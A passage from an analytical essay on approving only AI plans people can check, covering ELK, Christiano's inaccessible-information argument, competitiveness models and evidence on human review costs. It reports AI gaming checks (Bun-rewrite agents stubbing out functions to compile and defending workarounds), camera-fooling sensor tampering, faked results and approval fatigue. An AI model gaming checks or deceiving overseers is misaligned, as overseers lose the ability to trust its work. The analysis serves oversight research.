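They also propose allowing for errors in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. At an error rate of 0.1%, the guarantee for a 1,000-step plan would be only about 37%. Search makes this worse, because the planner will favour plans that exploit mistakes in the model, and an error rate measured on ordinary plans won't apply to those. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents keep refining a model that people can analyse formally and whose error they can measure. This should help with gradual changes in the world, but the refinement may come too late for the first plan that exploits a gap in the model.

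For now, proofs are most useful for parts of the vault that people built to follow exact rules. The owner could reasonably demand a proof that the lock software never opens both doors at once, but would need other kinds of evidence to judge whether the thief can cut through the wall.

### Programs that a trusted AI cannot judge

Proof also has limits within pure logic. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, define three properties:

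- An AI is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no AI can have all three. The argument adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on what mathematics and computers cannot settle. Suppose an AI, A, judges whether programs eventually halt, and A always finishes its work. Consider a program G that first queries A about whether G itself halts. G then runs forever if A answers that it halts, and stops at once if A gives any other response.

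An accurate A can't answer that G halts, because G would then run forever. It can't answer that G runs forever either, because G would then halt. So A gives no answer, and G halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this reasoning to prove that G halts, even though A can't give that answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning problems and to the question of whether a program ever does something harmful. They also prove a version with time limits, in which people have a short proof but the AI needs almost as long as the program takes to run. All of these results rely on problems built around the AI that has to solve them. They acknowledge that an accurate and trusted AI could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

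The theorem concerns an AI whose answers people believe without proof. An overseer who checks a proof of every answer doesn't need to assume that the AI is accurate. Without that assumption, she can't show that G halts, since A might wrongly say that it does. The theorem therefore doesn't identify anything that she can prove but the AI can't.

However, the owner does have to trust the proof checker, so the theorem still applies. Suppose developers build an automated system that gives an answer only when the checker accepts the AI's proof. People who trust the checker will also trust this system. There will then be some program, built around the system, that they can prove halts but the system can't. This means the system fails to approve something true, but it still never approves anything false. The theorem therefore limits how many plans an automatic checker can pass without undermining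 the plans that do pass. If the owner needed a plan that the system couldn't approve for this reason, she could approve it herself using her own proof.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics should be the easiest field for relying on machine-checked proofs, because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

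The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about half of the results were published without full verification. A complete Lean proof could not have contained the sign error, since the checker would have rejected the step.

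Ordinary reading may be a slow way to check the rest. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. When the writer asked ChatGPT about a high-profile result, it called the result "a serious hallucination". This criticism is useful if it leads a mathematician to a step she can see is wrong. Otherwise she has one AI's claim against another's, and the paper is no easier to check.

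Under a checkable-only rule, mathematicians would build on a result with a Lean proof once they had confirmed that the Lean statement matched the claim in the paper. Confirming this still takes expertise, because a slightly different definition or an extra assumption could turn a famous open problem into an easy exercise, and Lean would still accept the proof. But checking the statement is far less work than following a proof that experts find incomprehensible.

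The other results, more than half of the total, would have to wait until somebody understood or formalised them. That wait may be getting shorter. OpenAI reported that its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, took 88 hours to find and 17 to formalise and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. If those figures are typical, formal proof adds about a fifth to the time an AI spends on a result. The owner of the vault can't expect formal proof to add so little, because most of her work would go into the world model and the specification, and she can't use a proof checker to find out whether those are right.

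## The objection that unchecked systems will win

Even with assistants and proof checkers, the owner of the vault will reject some plans that would have worked. If nobody else had an AI like hers, she would lose only the benefit of those plans. But a thief with his own AI might carry out whatever plan it rated highest, so he would have more plans to choose from. A company or country that used only checkable plans would be at the same disadvantage if its rivals didn't follow that rule. Critics of the rule expect the rivals to win in the end, leaving careful people with little influence.

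Paul Christiano made an argument of this kind in 2020, the year before he and his colleagues published their report on ELK. It applies to anyone who can act only on facts that people can access, including an overseer who approves only what she can check.

### Accessible and inaccessible facts

Christiano starts with a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. Developers can train it by comparing its predictions with her words. The model may come to represent her thoughts in detail, because this helps it predict her words, but the developers have nothing to compare that representation with.

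He calls a fact *accessible* if people can get at it in either of two ways. They may be able to check it directly, with the help of other accessible facts. Or they may get it by *transfer*, which happens when the simplest model that answers questions they can check also answers some that they can't. If the simplest way to predict the next day were an accurate physical simulation, for example, the same simulation might also predict next year. *Inaccessible information* is everything else, which means facts an AI may know and use but which people can neither check nor obtain as a by-product of training on things they can check. Christiano gives pairs of examples:

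| What people can check | What they may want to know |
|---|---|
| What a bank statement shows | How much money they really have |
| What appears on a computer screen | Whether someone has broken into the computer |
| Whether a machine breaks tomorrow | Whether one of its parts has damage that is hard to see |
| Whether an argument convinces them | Whether the argument is correct |

Transfer probably won't reveal Alice's thoughts. The model represents them to predict her words, but it would need extra machinery to describe them. Developers who try to train this machinery run into the problem of the human simulator, which gives whatever answers they would find believable.

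The checkable-only rule is stricter than a rule of acting only on accessible facts. Next year's profits might be accessible by transfer from a model tested only on next week's, but an overseer who relied on that forecast would be trusting the AI without being able to check it. Christiano thinks this kind of transfer is risky. A rival willing to trust it would have an advantage over an overseer who followed the rule, even without any inaccessible information.

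### When inaccessible facts decide a competition

Christiano thinks inaccessible information becomes a safety problem if three conditions hold together:

1. People care about inaccessible facts, so they can't judge plans by accessible results alone.
2. Using inaccessible facts gives a system an advantage over those that can't use them.
3. Some AI systems can use inaccessible facts to gain influence, for instance because they pursue a long-term goal that is itself accessible.

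The first condition is hard to deny. People want to be happy, not just to look happy on camera, and they care about events that are far away or far in the future. Christiano considers whether people could get around this by leaving the distant questions for later and using AI in the meantime to gain resources and stay safe. They would still have to ask which plan would leave them in a good position next year, and the answer might depend on who really controls a bank account or whether an important secret has leaked.

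For the second condition, he imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B test. It shows two versions of something to different customers and keeps the one that does better on a measure it can easily check, such as sales. Christiano expects this company to use up everything it doesn't measure. Its software would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, its research would stop, it would struggle to hire anyone, and it would get into trouble with regulators.

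This example shows the danger of maximising what one can check, which is different from rejecting plans one can't check. An overseer who approved only checkable plans would reject a change that raised sales if she couldn't tell how it would affect the software or customers' goodwill. Her company would be more likely to miss opportunities than to ruin itself, though it could still decline if she were too cautious to approve repairs.

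In an interview, Christiano gives another example that is closer to the rule. An AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they refuse, he says, they permanently give up a large range of things their AI could do.

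They could also ask for another design, build a small version, or have physicists study the argument. The loss is permanent only if no trial, explanation or proof ever makes the design checkable. But these steps take time, and a small accelerator may not reveal what a large one would do. A rival who built the design without checking it might have results years earlier.

The number of plans like this depends on how much of its knowledge an AI can justify. Christiano worries less about scientific theories, which are usually simple, than about something like intuition. A person may sense that some code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is steadier than another, and have no justification except a record of being right. An AI could have a vast number of such intuitions. He mentions the hope that an AI could support most of its interesting conclusions with reasoning that people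 can follow. He is sceptical of this over the long term, but doesn't know how bad the problem will be early on.

Without the third condition, people would miss opportunities but would not be in danger. An AI trained on the rewards of the next 50 minutes might, by transfer, be able to predict its total reward over 50 years and plan for that. Christiano points out that AI can help people flourish only if one particular quantity, how well things are going for them, is accessible, but it can be dangerous if any long-term goal that benefits from influence is accessible.

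This condition is the most speculative, since a system that can predict a quantity 50 years ahead won't necessarily pursue it as a goal. Christiano thinks the best reason to expect models not to plan intelligently over such periods is that they lack the knowledge and ability. He thinks that once they have both, they will probably use them in situations unlike their training. He leaves open whether anybody would build such a system, deliberately or by accident.

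A human rival could supply the long-term goal himself, but his AI might fool him with faked results, so some of the advantage of accepting unchecked plans is illusory. For example, a company whose AI faked its accounts might go bankrupt. But other people would still be in danger if the plans gave the AI real influence, even if its user got nothing he wanted.

### Copying a rival's plan

People might not need better plans than a hostile AI if they could use its plans for their own purposes. In game theory, *strategy stealing* is a way to prove that the second player can't have a strategy that always wins in certain games, such as the board game Hex. If she had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow her strategy, since an extra move is never a disadvantage in Hex.

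Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any plan a hostile AI could use to gain influence, people with similar resources could use a similar plan to gain about as much. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would first need factories, power stations and defences. An AI working for people could build the same things, and the people could decide later what to do with them. If the assumption holds and people start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with roughly 99% of the influence over the future.

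But a good counterpart only helps if people can recognise it. If the rival's AI can tell that its plan, A, leads to paperclips, but nobody can tell that the counterpart, A*, leads to human flourishing, then only the rival can act.

The checkable-only rule makes such failures more common, because the overseer has to establish the important consequences of A* before anyone carries it out. Suppose the thief's AI finds a vibration that opens the vault's locks, and the owner's AI proposes a second vibration to cancel it. If the owner can't work out what the second vibration would do to the rest of the vault, she has to reject the plan. She may find it easier to copy plans that a rival has already tried. If the rival's factory adopted a strange layout and doubled its output, she would have evidence that the layout works, though not about any harm that takes longer to appear.

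Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, doubts the assumption for a more general reason. He compares an AI that defers to its user with an ideal strategist working for the user's true goals. The user will make mistakes, including failing to understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that goes along with those mistakes does worse than the strategist would, and hostile AI systems may exploit them. Dai sees a basic tension between deferring to people and staying competitive over the long term.

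Christiano replied that he meant an AI that makes its user money and keeps her in control of it, and whose judgement of which resources are useful reflects everything a hostile AI knows. He didn't mean one that follows narrow instructions, such as to start a car company. Dai answered that Christiano seemed to have a narrow idea of the user's wishes when arguing for safety and a much broader one when arguing for competitiveness. Christiano said that the narrow designs he had described elsewhere were meant for one step in training, not for the final AI that people would use.

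Even if this reply succeeds, it doesn't help the owner of the vault, because Christiano's AI would act on its own estimate of which resources matter, and she can't approve a plan on that basis. Dai also distinguishes between understanding an action and being able to evaluate it, which is more useful to her. An AI that takes only actions its user understands cannot copy a superhuman strategy. But the user may be able to evaluate an action, perhaps with help from other AIs, without fully understanding the reasons for it. The checkable-only rule allows such actions, so the number of strategies the owner can copy depends partly on how well methods such as debate work.

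### Making a model think in human terms

If developers could make an AI reason in terms people understand, more of its plans would be checkable. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited the public to suggest solutions to ELK, and one commenter proposed giving an AI a higher score during training if people who examined its internal workings could easily understand them. An AI with parts that clearly corresponded to diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one whose parts matched no human concept.

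Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the 2021 report, replied that the proposal fails because of a counterexample Christiano and colleagues had already given, "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent trains a neural network by making many small adjustments that reduce its errors. It may find ways of predicting the world that work better than anything people could discover and understand with the same computing power. A developer who insisted on human concepts could then end up with a worse predictor and lose to one who didn't. Cotra added that the proposal might work in practice if the loss in performance were small and developers coordinated to avoid the more dangerous approach. The Alignment Research Center was not looking for that kind of solution.

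The commenter asked why this objection wouldn't defeat every proposal, since they all push the AI away from the fastest and simplest approach. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, answered that it matters which part of the system becomes more expensive. He hoped that training an honest reporter would cost perhaps 10% as much as training the predictor. If the predictor cost $100 million, doubling the cost of the reporter would raise the total only from $110 million to $120 million. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts, however, could make all its forecasts worse.

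The checkable-only rule doesn't change how developers train the predictor, so it seems to do well by this standard. Its disadvantage comes later, when the owner rejects good plans because humans can't check them. ELK might have drawbacks too. One reviewer of Christiano's 2020 argument expected any method of extracting inaccessible information to reduce performance somewhat or introduce some new weakness.

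Buying more computers might not be enough to overcome the limits of what people can check. Another reply in the discussion of the prizes said that developers who would accept a loss of ability could train a model to predict what people would predict, and improve those predictions with science and debate. But its author knew of no easy way to build a safe AI with far greater than human ability whose only drawback was being much more expensive.

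Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, draws a broader conclusion in his *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*. He calls Christiano's argument a "fairly general and compelling knock-down" of an approach to building AI in which developers write an evaluation procedure and then search for whatever it ranks highest. The vault's planner works this way, and adding the overseer's approval changes only the evaluation. Flint contrasts search with design, in which people work out for themselves how something should function.

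"Knock-down" seems too strong, since Christiano calls his own argument informal and sees a reasonable chance that somebody will find a solution in one of its gaps. Flint's readers also had trouble separating design from search. One argued that if AlphaZero is a mixture of the two, then so is OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play a video game, because people designed its training algorithm. Another accepted this and thought that designers also search, in their imagination. If so, developers can decide how much to leave to search. They might design the vault's locks and wiring themselves and let the planner choose only the guards' timetable, which is much easier to check.

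### How much worse the best checkable plan is

A simple model shows roughly how much the owner loses by having fewer plans to choose from. Suppose the true values of plans follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000,000 plans is then worth about 4.86 on average. If the owner can check only 1% of the plans, and these are no better or worse than the rest, she has 10,000 to choose from, and the best is worth about 3.85 on average. She loses only about one standard deviation because, in this range, having ten times as many plans raises the average value of the best one by only about half a standard deviation.

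The value of a standard deviation depends on the task. If the average plan earns $100,000 and the standard deviation is $10,000, the best plan earns about $148,600 and the best checkable plan earns about $138,500, or 7% less. But in a field such as invention, a few ideas may be worth far more than the rest. If each standard deviation doubled a plan's value, the best checkable plan would be worth about half as much as the best plan overall.

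The best plans may also be the hardest to check, because they rely on facts that people don't know. A second score for each plan, also standard normal, can represent how easy the plan is to check. If the owner can check only the top 1% of plans on that score, the result depends heavily on the correlation between the two scores.

| Value and ease of checking | Correlation | Best checkable plan | Loss |
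|---|---|---|---|
| Better plans are easier to check | 0.5 | about 4.75 | 0.1 |
| Unrelated | 0 | about 3.85 | 1.0 |
| Better plans are harder to check | −0.5 | about 2.0 | 2.8 |

In the last case, roughly 20,000 of the million plans are better than the best one the owner can check. In the first case, the best plan she can check is almost as good as the best of the million. That could happen in a field where simple plans work best because they have fewer parts that can fail.

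A more powerful planner could make the loss either smaller or larger. If value and ease of checking are unrelated, searching 100 million plans instead of a million reduces the loss slightly, from about 1.0 to about 0.8. But if people could never check a plan worth more than 2.33, the level that only 1% of plans exceed, the loss would rise from at least 2.5 to at least 3.4, because further searching could not raise the best checkable plan above that level. Christiano's argument is much stronger if the second case is more realistic.

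These figures overstate what an unrestricted planner would achieve for its user, because they are calculated as if it could choose plans by their true value, when it has only forecasts of that value.

### How an advantage compounds

A slightly worse plan might not matter much if the owner loses out only once. It matters more if rivals can reinvest what they gain. Suppose the resources of people who accept unchecked plans grow by 30% a year, while those of people who follow the rule grow by 20%. After ten years, the first group's resources have grown to 13.8 times their original size and the second group's to 6.2 times. The ratio between them has changed by a factor of

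(1.30 / 1.20)¹⁰ ≈ 2.2.

If the groups started equal, the one not following the rule would have 69% of the total after ten years. But if the rule's followers started with 90%, they would still have about 80% after ten years, and the others would take about 27 years to catch up. A large majority can therefore keep its lead for some time despite a considerable disadvantage, and might use that time to restrain the others or to learn to check more plans.

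The calculation also assumes that the difference in growth lasts. If the careful group could copy successful plans two years after its rivals tried them, it could grow at 30% as well. It would stay two years behind, and the ratio would hold at about 1.7. Cleverness may also have diminishing returns. A factory can't grow faster than its supplies of steel and electricity, and a new drug still has to go through trials, however clever the plan. If such limits removed the advantage after five years, the ratio would stop at about 1.5.

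In *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, Xu argues that competitiveness matters a lot even under moderate pressure. The differences in efficiency he has in mind are more like "I only had support vector machines and you had SGD" than like one system being ten times worse than another. Support vector machines are an older machine-learning technique, and SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is a standard way to train neural networks. His comparison suggests that extra resources might not make up the difference. Someone whose system is ten times less efficient can buy ten times as many computers, but no realistic number of computers would let a support vector machine write software as well as a modern language model does.

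Xu was discussing a different safeguard, in which developers use interpretability tools to redirect an AI's existing abilities towards human values. Daniel Kokotajlo, who makes forecasts about AI, replied that he didn't expect so much competition. He thought developers with such tools could probably redirect all the AI systems that mattered, which would then serve human values inefficiently but well enough. The same reasoning would support the checkable-only rule if every important developer followed it. It is less reassuring if even one refuses, especially if its system is as far ahead as Xu's comparison suggests.

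Falling behind is also less serious if people can keep what they have. Christiano says that if property were completely secure, people could ignore the competition and develop AI as slowly and carefully as they liked. He thinks they can't in practice, because of violent conflict and because many resources have no owner yet. For example, he expects a country with a ten-year lead in technology to reach space first and claim more of its resources.

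Having a large share of the world's resources may not protect people from a single successful attack. If the thief's AI can find one way through the owner's locks tonight, he doesn't need to grow faster than her for ten years. Christiano expects inaccessible information to matter even more in fields such as cybersecurity and biology than in ordinary business. In those fields, a small advantage in planning could let an attacker do great damage before a difference in growth had time to matter.

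People would be tempted to accept unchecked plans even without competition. Christiano guesses that without competitive pressure the problem might still be about a third as large, because many people would deploy powerful AI as soon as it was practical in order to become richer. The owner might abandon the rule for the same reason, even if she had no thief to worry about.

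## What human checking costs in practice

How far a careful developer would fall behind depends partly on how much it loses by having people check its AI's work. Checking may delay a project, and people may reject good work because they can't follow it. Training an AI to make its work easier to follow may also make the work worse. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from software, where AI already writes much of the code and companies keep records of who reviewed it.

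### Waiting for reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double its engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main version. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

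Because the developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each one's output after starting with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They prefer the estimate that AI had raised a developer's output by 46% by April 2026. The average number of pull requests per developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3, but that increase also reflects changes that affected everyone. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

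The company as a whole ended up with 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It made up most of the difference with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
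| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much output the company would have lost by insisting on human review. The number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by a factor of about 3.1 × 21/39, or 1.7. If the company had kept the share at 39% without reviewers commenting on more pull requests than they did, total output could have grown by a factor of only 1.7 instead of 3.1, to a little over half of what the company achieved. It could probably have done better by asking developers to spend some of the time AI saved them on reviewing.

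Careful review also became slower. Before the increase, nine in ten merged pull requests that got a written comment took less than about 63 hours from first draft to merging. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

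Reviewing less seems to have done the company little harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or the missing human reviews had not been catching much. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss many defects and any damage to the code's long-term quality. The result also may not apply to the vault, because developers undo a change after somebody notices that it has done harm, while the most dangerous plans do harm that goes unnoticed.

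Unreviewed code may also be worth less than its volume suggests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers, matching each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. Using all the available tools, including agents that work unattended, raised the number of commits (recorded changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the supply of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release had not.

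Their explanation is that each stage of production needs human work as well as the output of the stage before, and that more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage with equal weights, which are chosen here only for simplicity, this means

output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where x is the amount of AI-written code and h is the human work that follows, and both start at 1. Tripling x raises output by about 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

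A company that limited its AI to a pace its reviewers could match would therefore lose less than you would expect from the growth in raw code. But the human work in this model includes deciding what to build and preparing releases, so review is only part of the bottleneck. A rival could also avoid this limit by giving the human stages to AI. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer advises businesses to look for where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there. At many software companies, that would probably mean automating review.

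### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project in which machines did most of the checking. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026, he used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at a time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the project looking good, though he gives a fairly detailed account of what went wrong.

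Bun already had tests that made more than a million checks on some platforms. The new version had to pass all the tests on six platforms, and Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls the tests "a crucial enabling factor", because they were written in a third language, TypeScript, and so could test both versions.

AI also reviewed every line. At least two other copies of Claude examined each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, with instructions to look for errors. In one case, they found code that looked plausible and had passed the compiler (the program that turns code into a form a computer can run) but would have released the same memory twice.

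Sumner's own checks were selective. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and read the resulting guides. He watched the process for most of the 11 days and read a lot of the new code beside the old. He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies and that the tests were really running.

The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Someone reading 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours to read them, or roughly a working year. Sumner estimates that writing the new version by hand would have taken three engineers a year. On these assumptions, reading everything would have been much less work than writing it, but even with six readers, the 11-day project would have taken more than two months. Automated checking and repair already took up most of the 11 days. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite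 with AI?*, the first full translation took about two days, and none of it compiled.

Partway through, Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, and some copies of Claude replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders that compiled but did nothing. Others wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He could correct it because he was watching and the workarounds were easy to recognise.

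The new version passed every test but still contained at least 19 new faults, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost identical in both languages. In Zig, the line recorded a file and checked the result. In Rust, the compiler keeps the line in the version developers use for testing but removes all of it from the version users get. A reader who didn't know this rule could have compared the two lines and approved the change, as the vault's overseer did with the fan plan.

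Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 faults in the old one, and the project looks like a success, but the case was unusually favourable. The old program described in detail what the new one should do, and Sumner could merge the code without releasing it to users. A strict overseer could have accepted the tests as a trial, but she would have had to decide whether they covered everything important.

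### How often people read what they approve

Requiring human approval helps only if people look at what they are approving. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off, and 62% of users had turned them off at some point or told the program to stop asking about system commands. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue".

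Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the experimenters replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

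The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose, so people may do better with their own code. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing human approval with the classifier. But it found a difference in the same direction in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose which method to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

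Experience seems to make people less inclined to approve each step. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* summarises another Anthropic study, in which new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that the experienced users interrupted the AI more often. They may have been supervising by watching for trouble and stepping in. That can work well if they can undo the damage, but under the checkable-only rule the overseer must decide before the AI acts.

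Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run single commands. Some of those rejections probably reflected a change of mind or a matter of taste, but the difference still suggests that an overseer should focus on a few important decisions. This is awkward for process supervision, which works best when each step is small, because small steps require many more approvals.

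Using AI may also leave people less able to check its work. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed software developers, who said that with AI they reviewed fewer pull requests, felt less control over how their code was designed, and more often lost track of what the code was supposed to do. They also reported spending less time reading documentation and running code step by step to see how it worked. An overseer who stops doing these things may save time at first but later be able to check fewer plans.

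### When people overrule a better system

Delay matters less if the owner can wait, but she may still lose good plans because she misjudges them or can't tell that they are good. The broadest evidence on combining human judgement with AI is a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If the AI was better than the people, adding people lowered its performance. The losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks.

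The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, so they used AI systems far weaker than current ones. If the pattern still holds, a human veto should reduce performance more as AI overtakes people in more fields. But most experiments of this kind measure average performance, which can make a useful veto look harmful.

Suppose an AI proposes 100 plans, of which 90 are good. The overseer approves 80% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones, so the owner carries out 72 good plans and 2 bad ones. The overseer judges only 80 of the 100 plans correctly, whereas approving every plan would be correct for 90. If each good plan gains 1 and each bad plan loses k, carrying out every plan is worth 90 − 10k and carrying out only the approved plans is worth 72 − 2k. The overseer's veto is therefore worthwhile if a bad plan loses more than 2.25 times what a good plan gains, and losing the diamond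 is presumably much worse than that.

An overseer's veto adds to an automatic check only if the overseer catches some bad plans that the check misses. Anthropic's testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Experts with time to think seem to contribute more. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. A human and an AI reviewer overlapped on 5.1% of their points, about as little as two human reviewers, at 3.4%. Two AI reviewers overlapped on 20.9%. Three AI reviewers together reproduced less than half of the specific criticisms that a human panel made, so they could not have replaced it. They would still have been a useful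 addition, because 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. This helps the case for the checkable-only rule, since the overseer can use any criticism she can confirm.

These studies measure how well people judge, but they provide little evidence of how many good plans people would reject solely because they couldn't follow them. OpenAI's recent mathematics manuscripts provide some evidence for one field. Under the rule, more than half of the results would have to wait until people could check them, and some of those are probably correct and important.

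### The price of making work readable

Developers could save some of these plans by training the AI to present its work in a way people can follow. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much this reduces performance on school mathematics problems. They trained a large model to write solutions and a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge them. The large model had to write solutions that the verifier would accept, some correct and some deliberately wrong. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds and repeated the process.

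People with limited time became better at checking the honest solutions as training went on. However, the large model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did from training on correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". People also became worse at recognising the deliberately wrong solutions, so the overseer couldn't treat a clear explanation as a sign of honesty.

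Estimates from 2025 mostly concern the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that its R1 model tended to mix languages while reasoning. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that many produced partly unreadable reasoning even when their final answers were clear. Accuracy fell by 53% when models had to answer using only the readable parts. Yet when Jose sampled many attempts at the same question, the more readable ones were no less accurate. A model may rely on whatever it has already written, readable or not, even though it could have reached the answer just as well with readable reasoning. If so, the 53% drop greatly overstates how much accuracy models would lose if all their reasoning had to be readable.

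Developers may also be able to gain readability by using more computing power. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one while being easier to monitor.

The checkable-only rule requires readable reasoning only when the owner can't establish a plan's consequences in some other way, such as a trial or a proof. She could therefore lose almost nothing by following the rule on some tasks but, if Kirchner and colleagues' result is typical, a substantial amount on others.

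### Tasks with automatic scores

Recent progress in AI gives some reason to expect that the most powerful plans will tend to be easy to check, whereas the objection that unchecked systems will win assumes they will tend to be hard to check. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, because reinforcement learning depends on scoring a very large number of attempts. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), says that this training requires a task that can be restarted, attempted many times efficiently and rewarded automatically. Willison also quotes him as saying that training on automatically verifiable rewards, such as those for mathematics and coding puzzles, became the main new stage in building language models in 2025.

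If AI improves fastest at tasks where people can tell good work from bad, a developer who kept to those tasks would give up relatively little, because rivals' systems would be weakest at the tasks it avoided. This is probably the best empirical reply to Christiano's argument, and rapid progress in mathematics and programming supports it.

But an automatic test of results is different from a person knowing what a plan will do. Wei gives the example of a website such as Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. A visitor can confirm that photographs load and messages arrive, but not that the site keeps her password safe or that its owners aren't selling her messages. Training that rewarded only what she could see would not reward an AI for protecting her password or her messages.

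The vault could meet all of Karpathy's conditions. Developers could simulate it, restart the simulation after every attempted theft, run millions of attempts, and give a reward whenever the camera showed a diamond in the morning. An AI should learn this task quickly. If the simulation was accurate enough to include ways of deceiving the camera, the AI might also learn to tamper with the sensors. The placeholders in the Bun project were a mild version of this, because they removed the compiler's errors without making the program work.

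Tests of results also come too late if the result is harmful. A developer can run a program in isolation and delete it if it fails, before anyone depends on it. But if the owner has to carry out a plan on the real vault to learn its score, she has already accepted the risk. An automatic test makes a plan checkable only if she can run the test safely beforehand, the AI can't influence the outcome, and she knows which important consequences the test covers. Bun's tests came close to meeting these conditions for most of the program's ordinary behaviour.

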